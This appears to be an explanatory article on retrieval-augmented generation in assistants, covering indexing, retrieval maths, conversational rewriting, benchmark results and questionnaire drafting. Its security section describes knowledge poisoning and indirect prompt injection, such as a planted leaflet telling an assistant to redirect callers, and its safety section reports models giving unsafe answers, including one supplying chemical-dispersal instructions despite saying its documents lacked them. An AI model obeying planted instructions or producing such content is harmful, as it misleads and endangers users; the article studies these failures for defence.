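# Retrieval-augmented generation in conversational AI: how it works, its use for questionnaires, and its safety problems

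## How a conversational assistant answers from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The documents may be web pages, company manuals or lecture notes from a university course. The term dates from 2020, and the design has since become the usual way to make an assistant answer from text its model was not trained on. Developers use it for open-ended questions and for structured tasks, such as questionnaires and intake forms, in which the conversation must cover fixed items in a fixed way. The answers depend on the document collection as well as the model, so an outdated page, or one that somebody planted, can produce a wrong answer.

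### What training leaves out

A language model stores what it learns from a large body of text in its parameters, numbers that stay fixed once training stops, so they contain nothing written later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists training data up to June 2026 and a release date of September 1, so the model's newest training data was about two months old at release. Anthropic plans to keep the model available until at least September 2027, when that data will be more than a year old. In its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic warns that models may give inaccurate answers about events after their cutoff.

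Even a newer model lacks private text, such as a client's files or a clinic's appointment rules, because it was never in the training data. Developers can sometimes train a model further on such text, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why they often cannot or should not. Further training requires access to the model's parameters, which sellers of closed models do not provide. It also costs more as the amount of text grows, and it can damage abilities the model already had. A model that lacks a fact may invent an answer, and even when its answer is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports it.

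If a collection is small, pasting all the documents into the conversation can work instead of retrieval. GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a limit of a million for each of its current models. Tang and colleagues report that when researchers compared the two approaches on questions whose evidence fits within the model's limit, the model that received everything scored 3.6 to 13.1% higher on average than the one using retrieval, but cost much more. Large collections don't fit. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, searched a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. That is about 2.1 billion words, roughly two thousand times what GPT-6 Astra can accept.

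Lewis and colleagues also showed that a system's knowledge can be updated by replacing its documents, without retraining the model. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each post. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% and 4% when the Wikipedia version and the year did not match. Easy updating is the attraction of the design, but it is also the source of its security problem, because anyone who can change the documents can change the answers.

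### From documents to an index

Before anyone asks a question, the developer assembles the corpus, the collection of documents the system can search. The corpus for a small clinic's website assistant might include the opening hours, the parking fees and a few dozen leaflets.

Software then cuts each document into passages, often called chunks, because a long document covers too many subjects to match any one question well. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word passages with no overlap. OpenAI's *File search* guide, which describes the tool as built for the company's Assistants interface, gives a default of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. A 4,000-token leaflet then yields nine passages instead of five, and most sentences appear in two of them. The overlap reduces the risk that a badly placed cut will separate related information. If a cut separates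 the clinic's Saturday hours from the words "except in August", the first passage misleads anyone who reads it alone. More careful methods use a language model to find where one subject ends and the next begins, or process the whole document first so that each passage's representation reflects its surroundings. These usually require an extra pass over the corpus. As Tang and colleagues point out, all these methods cut the documents before the first question arrives, when it is not yet possible to tell whether the cuts are good.

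Next, an embedding model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. OpenAI's default is 256 numbers per passage. The system stores these lists in an index, a data structure that finds passages close in meaning to the question without comparing the question with every passage, which matters when there are 21 million of them.

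### Finding and ranking passages

When a question comes in, the system embeds it too, and the retriever selects the passages most similar to it. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question q and a passage d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator divides out the lengths, so only direction counts. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

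Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds. A visitor asks the clinic's assistant when the clinic opens on Saturday. The question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the corpus holds three passages whose embeddings have the same length.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday hours | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
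| Weekday hours | (0, 5) | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Parking fees | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

A system set to keep two passages takes the first two and drops the parking fees. It keeps the weekday hours, which cannot answer the question, because it returns two passages however poor the second one is. A minimum score helps with that. At a threshold of 0.9, only the Saturday hours would remain. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, a higher threshold may also exclude useful passages. Some systems, including that of Lewis and colleagues, skip the division and rank by the dot product alone, so an embedding's length affects its rank. If the weekday passage's embedding were (0, 10), its dot product would be 40 and it would come first, although its cosine similarity would still be 0.80.

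Embeddings handle paraphrase well but are weaker on exact strings such as a product number or a surname. Older keyword methods have the opposite strengths. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It beat Lewis and colleagues' embedding-based retriever on a fact-checking test, and they suggest this may be because the claims were full of names. Many products therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings. OpenAI's version uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage points based on its position in each list, and developers can set how much weight each list gets.

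The retriever is fast because it embeds the question and each passage separately, but this also means it never compares them word by word. A reranker makes that comparison and reorders the retrieved passages. Because it is slower, it processes only this shortlist. Some rerankers are language models that receive the candidate passages and sort them.

Systems differ a good deal in how many passages they give the model. The university course assistant evaluated in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) used the top seven. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Customizing chunk size for file_search tool*, quotes the company's documentation as allowing up to 20, or 16,000 tokens per reply at 800 tokens each. Fewer passages save time and money but may lower the quality of the answer, according to a newer edition of OpenAI's *File search* guide. However, language models make poorer use of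 material in the middle of a long text, so adding a passage can make the model miss the relevant one.

### From passages to an answer

The model then receives the system instructions, the conversation and the retrieved passages. Together these form its context, which is all the text it processes when it answers. Ordinary program code assembles this text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code that builds the prompt, calls outside tools such as search and tracks the state of the task. Developers usually label the passages as reference material, but the labels are also text, and the model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens.

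The original design of 2020 kept the passages apart. Write x for the question, y for a possible answer and z for a passage. Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer as

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), with the sum running over the retrieved passages z.

Here p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes the answer after reading the question together with that one passage. Say the retriever keeps three passages with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model would give a certain answer with probability 0.9 after the first, 0.2 after the second and 0.1 after the third. Then

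p(y|x) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61.

The system computes the weights from the similarity scores by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become roughly 6, 3 and 1, and then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which passage to retrieve.

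They also built a variant that recomputes the weighted sum for every token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When this variant wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage dominated as it began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. The weights evened out after the first token of each title, and the model could finish the titles from its own parameters.

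Most later assistants skip the sum and place the passages in the context one after another. Tang and colleagues describe this as the default because it works with any model that accepts a longer prompt. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) presents the 2020 formula as the theory of RAG, but then gives a step-by-step procedure that joins the question and all the passages into one text.

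The difference between the two arrangements matters for safety. In the weighted sum, a passage with weight 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the probability of any answer. A shared context has no such limit, so even the lowest-ranked passage can determine the answer if the model relies on it.

The instructions determine whether the user can see any of this. OpenAI's file search attaches references to the files behind an answer. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition on multi-turn RAG whose designers instructed the model to answer as if it already knew the information and to leave out source numbers. This makes the conversation flow better but removes the user's easiest way to check the answers.

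### What conversation adds

The process described so far assumes that each question makes sense by itself. People rarely keep asking such questions in a conversation. They leave out names they have already mentioned and build on earlier answers, as *CMT-RAG* (2026) notes. A tutor would understand a student who types "Can you explain more?", but an embedding of those four words will not be close to that of any particular lecture. The course assistant in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* therefore embedded only the first message as written. For each later message, a language model wrote a self-contained search query based on the message and the preceding conversation, and the system used that query only for retrieval.

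*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), another entry in the same competition, gives an example of this step, called query rewriting. A user asks who takes photos of planes in the air, then adds that they meant photos *in the air*. The system rewrites this as a question about who takes photos of airplanes while they are in the air. In both entries, the rewriter was instructed to add nothing new. The H-RAG rewriter received only the last three exchanges and was instructed to return a question unchanged if it was already clear.

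A simpler option than rewriting the question is to search with the latest message alone, or with all the user's messages joined together. Suppose the visitor to the clinic's website, having learned the Saturday hours, asks "And does it cost extra?" The latest message alone might bring up the parking fees, and all the messages together might bring up the opening hours again. A good rewrite would ask whether a Saturday appointment costs extra, which would give the search a chance of finding the answer. Handa and Azad (2026) compared the two simpler methods in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* and found in simulations that answers got worse with both.

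Rewriting can also lose information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) points out that a shortened version of a conversation may preserve what the user wants but drop whether they accepted a suggestion, merely acknowledged it or corrected it later. This is a serious problem for questionnaires. The PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, scores each item from 0 to 3. A respondent might first say that a problem bothered them on several days (1 point), then correct this to more than half the days (2 points). If the history the model receives omits the correction, the total will be one point too low, and the retrieved documents won't reveal the error.

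The conversation history grows with each question. By the tenth, the context may hold nine earlier questions, their answers and new passages, and the model has to find the relevant part among all of it. Some systems therefore store notes from earlier exchanges and search them as they would search documents. *CMT-RAG* saves each sub-question with its reasoning, so that the system can retrieve the step a later question depends on. Stored memory turns the assistant's earlier output into a source, so the assistant can later use its own mistakes as evidence.

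A larger change is that in newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search as it works. In the standard design, the system searches once, with the user's question, whether or not the question calls for it. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agentic systems as controlling when, what and how to retrieve. Commercial assistants already work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool, Claude determines when to search and can search several times within one request. In the experiments in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), the agents could search up to four times and received three passages each time, so one answer could draw on up to twelve passages.

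Tang and colleagues call a system agentic only if the model can change its next step based on what it has found, since a fixed program can also search several times. In one system they report, which sorted questions by difficulty, a direct answer took 0.35 seconds, an answer with one search 3.08 seconds, and an answer with several rounds of searching 27.18 seconds. Models are also poor at judging what they know, so a model that decides when to search may skip a search it needed. For simple questions, a fixed procedure can be faster and more reliable. The same is probably true for much of a questionnaire, where the next item is known in advance and the model has little to decide.

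### Relevant passages, grounded answers and true answers

Relevance, grounding and truth can each be present without the others. People often overlook this when they say that retrieval makes an assistant accurate because its answers rest on documents. A passage is relevant if it bears on the question. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support its claims, whether or not those passages are true. An answer is true if it matches the facts. If the clinic in fact opens at 9:00 on Saturdays, all of the following can happen.

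| Passage retrieved | Answer given | Relevant passage? | Grounded answer? | True answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Saturday hours (9:00) | 9:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's Saturday hours (10:00) | 10:00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parking fees | 9:00 | No | No | Yes |
| Current Saturday hours (9:00) | 10:00 | Yes | No | No |

The second row is the dangerous one for anyone who relies on citations. The assistant worked as designed and the user can check the source, but the answer is wrong. Lewis and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020, writing that Wikipedia, or any other source, would probably never be entirely factual.

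The case in the third row also occurs. On one set of questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have rested on clues in the documents, and others presumably came from the model's parameters. A citation can then mislead even when the answer is right, because, as Tang and colleagues note, a model may attach a source to information already in its parameters. An accurate citation therefore does not establish that the passage produced the answer.

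Researchers can test whether a model answers from the retrieved passage or from its own memory by changing the passage and watching the answer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tested ATLAS, an earlier retrieval-based model, by giving it passages with a false fact, such as Milan in place of the right city. If the model answered Milan, it was following the passage, and if it gave the right city, it was using its memory. ATLAS sometimes followed the passage and sometimes used its memory. Neither behavior is safe in general, because a model that always follows its documents will repeat false ones, and a model that relies on its memory will ignore corrections, such as a page the developer added last week.

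Scoring only the final answer reveals little about how the system produced it. A wrong answer may mean that the retriever never found the evidence or that the model had it and ignored it, and these faults need different fixes.

### Where outside content gets in

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the pipeline into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. Outside text enters at the first stage, whenever the corpus takes in web pages, uploaded files or shared documents that people other than the developer can edit. A live web search brings in pages that nobody has reviewed. Text can also enter through memory, because a later conversation can retrieve what an earlier one stored. If the corpus contains private records, the assistant can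 also leak them by quoting them to the wrong person.

Knowledge poisoning is one of two kinds of attack that use the inward route. An attacker places false or manipulative documents in the corpus so that later answers change. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's conversation, and the documents can keep affecting answers until somebody removes them.

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the model reads. The model may follow them as if they came from the user or the developer, because commands and reference material both reach it as text in the same context.

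At the clinic, a planted page with the wrong Saturday hours would be poisoning. A leaflet with a hidden instruction for the assistant to refer every caller to a different practice would be an injection. The categories overlap because an attacker can plant a document containing a hidden instruction in the corpus. Checking facts would help against the false hours but do little against the hidden instruction, which may contain no false statements.

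In either case, the planted document does harm only if the retriever selects it for a question that somebody actually asks and the model then repeats the false claim or obeys the instruction. These two conditions match Xu and colleagues' description of the injected passages in one well-known attack as both retrievable and answer-directing.

An attack using a planted page succeeds only if the retriever selects the page and the model then acts on it, so its success rate is the product of the rates for these two steps. If the retriever selects the page for half of the relevant questions, and the model acts on it in 40% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 20% of the questions. Published attack success rates, meaning the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurred, are therefore hard to compare unless one knows which steps the test included. An experiment that puts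 the malicious passage straight into the context measures only the second step. The rate could be much lower in a real system, where the retriever must first select the passage from among thousands of others.

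## Benchmark tests with no attacker

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Most RAG benchmarks use ordinary documents, such as Wikipedia articles, that nobody has tampered with for the test, so any wrong or unsafe answer comes from the system and not from an attacker.

### Invented facts with and without retrieval

An early hope for RAG was that it would stop chatbots from inventing facts, which researchers call hallucination. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) tested this on chats from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one of the two people talking could consult Wikipedia. The paper compared BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, with versions that searched Wikipedia before replying. Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies per system, on topics missing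 from the training chats, and marked a reply as a hallucination if any of it was factually wrong.

| System | Passages retrieved | Replies with a factual error | Replies rated engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Weighted sum, once per answer | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| Weighted sum, recomputed for every token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| Weighted sum, recomputed for every token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
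| Passages processed separately, then combined | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Passages processed separately, then combined | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

Every version with retrieval made far fewer errors than BART alone, but retrieving more passages did not help. In the last design, going from 5 to 25 passages raised the error rate from 7.9 to 19.8%. With 100 replies each, that increase is probably not due to chance, but the difference between 9.6 and 17.0% could easily be.

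One exchange concerned the French footballer Thierry Henry, who was born in 1977. Without retrieval, BART gave his birth year as 1931 and wrote that he played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval gave the right year but called him the current manager of Monaco. This answer was grounded in the researchers' copy of Wikipedia, but he had stopped managing Monaco after the copy was made.

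BART is very small by today's standards, and its 68% figure is out of date. But much larger models still produce unsupported claims, even when given the right document.

### How often current models stay within a document

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, includes a grounding test with no retriever. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then judge whether the document supports every claim in the response. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. The judges also fail responses that are too vague to be useful. Otherwise, a model could score well by answering a question about falling revenue with "the company faced challenges."

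Separate tests measure how well models answer factual questions from memory and with a search tool.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Newer models are not reliably better grounded. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 13 points on memory and 20 on search but scored 5 points lower on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. All three companies have released stronger models since these results came out in December 2025. In March 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78.9% on memory and 85.6% on search, but gains on those two tests are poor evidence of better grounding.

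A score of 69% means that every claim was supported in 69% of responses, not that 31% of all claims were unsupported. If a response makes ten independent claims and each has a 96.4% chance of being supported, the response has a 69% chance of passing (0.964 to the tenth power). Long answers therefore fail more often than short ones, even when each claim is equally likely to be supported.

The judges are a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that people considered 252 of these grounded and 68 not. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught 46, but it also rejected 69 of the grounded ones. Calling every response grounded would have matched the human raters 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. It would also have missed every ungrounded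 response, which is why the researchers did not choose their judges by accuracy. On average, the two judges rated about 70% of the sample grounded, compared with 79% for the human raters. The leaderboard is probably better for spotting large differences between models than for estimating how often any one of them is grounded.

### Questions that depend on earlier questions

A real conversation also requires the system to find new passages as the subject shifts. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this, built at IBM Research. Paid annotators chatted with a working RAG assistant. At each turn, they wrote a question, then corrected the set of retrieved passages and the answer before going on. They changed 92% of the answers.

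The benchmark contains 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, that draw on Wikipedia, posts from a financial advice forum, US government pages and a cloud computing company's manuals. The conversations yield 842 tasks, each consisting of a question and the conversation before it. Some questions have no answer in the documents, and a system scores 1 for saying it does not know and 0 for answering them. On answerable questions, it scores 0 for saying it does not know, and otherwise gets a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its answer.

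Retrieval was much worse after the first question. The best of three retrievers, with query rewriting, returned 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for opening questions and 47% for later ones. Unclear wording explains little of this drop, since the figure was only 48% for later questions that made sense by themselves, compared with 42% for the other later questions. The annotators' method may explain more. They opened each conversation with a prepared question, which in two of the four collections had come from a document chosen beforehand, and then deliberately asked questions that needed other passages.

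Katsis and colleagues then tested how well models answer, using tasks that needed at most two passages. A panel of judge models gave GPT-4o 0.73 when it had exactly the right passages, 0.68 when irrelevant passages were added, and 0.66 when it had whatever the retriever found. The annotators' own answers scored 0.94, but a high score was guaranteed because the judges compared every answer with the annotators'. Human raters saw a smaller gap, giving GPT-4o 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the passages on answerable questions and the annotators' answers 3.8. The correlation between the panel's scores and the raters' preferences was only 0.33, and the other automatic measures did worse.

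### What a conversation costs

In MTRAG, the later questions differ from the earlier ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. Handa and Azad avoided this problem by asking the same question in three ways: in full, as a list of clues in one message, and as one clue per message. One of their questions is who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the last version, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the show.

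The tests used ten language models and seven retrievers, plus a condition without retrieval, on 750 questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o-mini played the user in 1.5 million simulated conversations. The score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Full question | One clue per message | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 19.0 | 17% |
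| Search with all the user's messages | 43.6 | 38.5 | 11.7% |
| Search with the latest message only | 43.6 | 36.5 | 16.3% |

Retrieval nearly doubled the scores but did not remove the loss. If anything, the table understates the loss, because the clue-by-clue version gave the model several attempts and each conversation was scored by its best answer.

The list of clues contains the same information as the full question in different words, so any drop between the two comes from the rewording. With BM25, the keyword method, scores fell 11.7 points after the rewording but recovered 5.2 when the clues came over several messages, because the system got to search again. Three other retrievers lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points from the rewording, probably because they first use a language model to pick out names or keywords. One of them, HippoRAG, lost another 3.4 points when the clues came separately.

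Better searching would not close the whole gap between the two versions. When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which both versions had retrieved all the supporting passages, the clue-by-clue version still scored 11.6 points lower. The model had received the evidence over several turns but failed to combine it.

Most of the decline was in consistency. Over five runs of each question, the gap between good runs (the 90th percentile) and bad runs (the 10th) grew from 13.4 points to 19.7, while the 90th percentile fell by only 1.9 points. The systems could often still produce the right answer, but a person who asks only once may get a bad run.

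The loss also varied a lot between models. The top scorer, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average, and Gemma-4-31B, a mid-ranking open model from Google, lost 0.7. Restating all the clues in a final message recovered at least 92% of the loss for the three retrievers that handled rewording well, but only 7 to 39% for the other four. An intake assistant could try restating a person's answers before its last search, but this is a guess, because the experiment used trivia questions and didn't test form-filling.

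The studies disagree about whether a search without query rewriting should include earlier messages or only the latest one. Handa and Azad got better results from all the user's messages than from the latest one with six of their seven retrievers. Shuster and colleagues also found that searching with the latest turn alone was much worse. Katsis and colleagues got better results with the latest turn alone, because longer histories kept bringing back the same passages. Differences between the conversations probably explain much of the disagreement. In MTRAG, 555 of 675 later questions made sense by themselves, whereas in the simulations almost every message was a fragment.

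### Missing, distracting and conflicting passages

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failed searches from failures of the model by checking whether the context was sufficient, meaning that it contained everything needed for a definitive answer. If the question is where Bob was born, a passage stating that his mother was born in New York is not sufficient. The context becomes sufficient if another passage adds that all her children were born there. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 human-labeled examples, so the researchers used it to sort larger sets of questions.

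Missing information was common. In MuSiQue, one of the sets that Handa and Azad later used, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though each came with 20 text snippets. Models still correctly answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient context. In some cases they had the fact in their parameters, and in others the snippets supplied half the answer or a yes-or-no question allowed a lucky guess. A developer who blocked every answer with insufficient context would also block these correct answers.

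Passages on the right subject can also lower accuracy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark. The models answered 4 to 10% correctly without documents and 82 to 92% with documents containing the answer. When the context mixed such documents with distracting ones, accuracy fell to between 20 and 33%. The mixed context also limited how much useful evidence the models received, so distraction may not explain the whole drop. In MTRAG, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on the mix of passages, and neither result reliably predicts how a particular product will perform.

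Conflicting sources have received less attention in these tests. Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient. Two clinic leaflets with different Saturday hours would be insufficient unless something in them showed which was right. The best reply would be to point out the conflict, but Joren and colleagues give no separate figures for such cases. They also describe conflicts between a passage and the benchmark's answer key. A passage with a wrong answer still counts as sufficient because the rater has no way of knowing that the answer is wrong, and a model that follows the passage is then marked wrong.

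The remaining failure is answering when the model should say "I don't know". Retrieval can make this worse. When it was added, the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is good, because the retrieved passages supplied many answers. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the passages didn't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident.

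Declining more often can reduce wrong answers, but it also leaves answerable questions unanswered. In MTRAG, two of the smaller Llama models did well on unanswerable questions only because they said "I don't know" too often, including when the answer was there. The FACTS search test, which covers newer models, shows the trade-off more clearly. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9% of the questions and got 9.9% wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% and got 11.8% wrong. Whether about two fewer wrong answers per hundred questions are worth about twelve more refusals depends on the use, though for medication questions they probably are.

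Joren and colleagues also tried to improve the decision whether to answer. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. The share of correct answers among those the system gave rose by 2 to 10%. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

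### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Models also learn in training to refuse harmful requests, but An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that retrieval made most of the eleven models they tested less safe. They asked 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, classified the responses. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval.

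Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but that does not fully explain the increase. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a passage that both of the researchers' judge models considered harmful, and the increase remained in the other 94.7%.

| Model | Unsafe without retrieval | Unsafe with harmless passages | Unsafe with a harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
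| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

A safe model with safe documents can still give unsafe answers. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous knowledge from its own parameters, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct requests better than requests to summarize sources. A single passage was enough to change some models' behavior, and more passages tended to make their answers less safe.

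Gemma-7B, the apparent exception, had a low rate of unsafe answers in good part because it was bad at finding answers in the passages. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions that the passages answered.

The 94.7% figure warrants caution for three reasons. A passage counted as harmful only if both judge models flagged it, so some harmful passages may have been counted as harmless. The instructions also differed between the conditions with and without retrieval, so the documents were not the only change. Finally, "unsafe" covers a wide range, from malware to tailored financial advice.

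Indira Saravanan and Fraser repeated the test in September 2026 with more control over the documents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and used 346 of them. They gave each model no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it.

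All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the documents contained the answer. They reproduced the harmful answer accurately in 41 to 91% of cases, compared with 6 to 26% without documents. All five were safest with random documents, which counts against the theory that long contexts alone weaken safety training. Results were mixed when the documents covered the topic but did not contain the answer, the condition closest to the 2025 finding. Three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With documents on the topic, it said they lacked the information, then gave instructions anyway.

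The 2025 effect occurs in some models but is less general than it first appeared. The larger danger in this test is a corpus that contains the harmful answer. Testing a model without retrieval is not enough to rule out either problem. For example, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with relevant ones.

The reason for a refusal also matters. With random documents, many refusals were on the grounds that the documents did not mention the topic. In one such response, Phi-4 explained that its documents were about gardening. This reply is harmless but offers little protection, because that reason for refusing disappears once somebody adds the missing page to the corpus.

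The rates are uncertain because the three judges often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. The five models tested are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small increase in the 2025 study suggests that good training can prevent most of the effect, but neither study covers the commercial models people use now.

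### Real users, changing documents and hostile content

Simulated users are easier to serve than real ones. Katsis and colleagues also had a language model generate 200 conversations over the same documents. The generated conversations drew on 4.6 different passages each, compared with 16.9 for the human-written ones, and every model scored higher on faithfulness in them. Handa and Azad's simulated user supplied one accurate clue at a time, whereas a patient may misremember, change the subject or give up. MTRAG's human annotators also differed from real users, because they were working under instructions to vary their questions and had no stake in the answers.

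Benchmarks also need answers that stay the same. For the FACTS search test, raters removed any question whose answer they expected to change within five years. That makes scoring possible, but it excludes questions about opening hours, prices and most of what people ask on a clinic's website. A system could therefore do well on the test and still give out-of-date opening hours.

The harmful passages in these tests came from ordinary Wikipedia articles, and no one wrote any of the documents to fool an assistant. An attacker could do more harm by writing a false page to match a particular question. On the other hand, many products may be safer than the tested models because they add their own filters and safety instructions. Only audits of the products can show how much those help.

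Structured tasks are also missing. The people who wrote the FACTS grounding requests were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. A model's FACTS score therefore doesn't show whether it would ask all nine PHQ-9 items as written or add up the answers correctly.

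## Questionnaires written, completed or scored without human respondents

Retrieval can supply a questionnaire's questions, its answers, or explanations for respondents. An assistant for the clinic's intake form, for example, could search published forms to draft questions, search a patient's old letters to fill in answers, or search the leaflets when a patient asks what a question means. If it uses a poor source, badly drafted questions affect everyone who fills in the form, whereas a wrong answer puts a false statement into one patient's record. Researchers have tested these two uses offline, with stored documents and simulated people. Testing explanations requires real respondents, so the next section covers those trials.

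### Drafting the questions

*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a research question into a survey. The system searches a database of questions from existing surveys and keeps the ten closest to the research question by cosine similarity. It also fetches five recent news articles, which GPT-4 summarizes. GPT-4o then drafts the questionnaire with the retrieved questions and the news summary in its context.

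In a preliminary test, the researchers varied the context they gave the model. More context made the questions more specific but often less relevant to the research question. For example, a model asked to write about trust in Congress might write about a budget dispute instead if it has just received five articles about that dispute.

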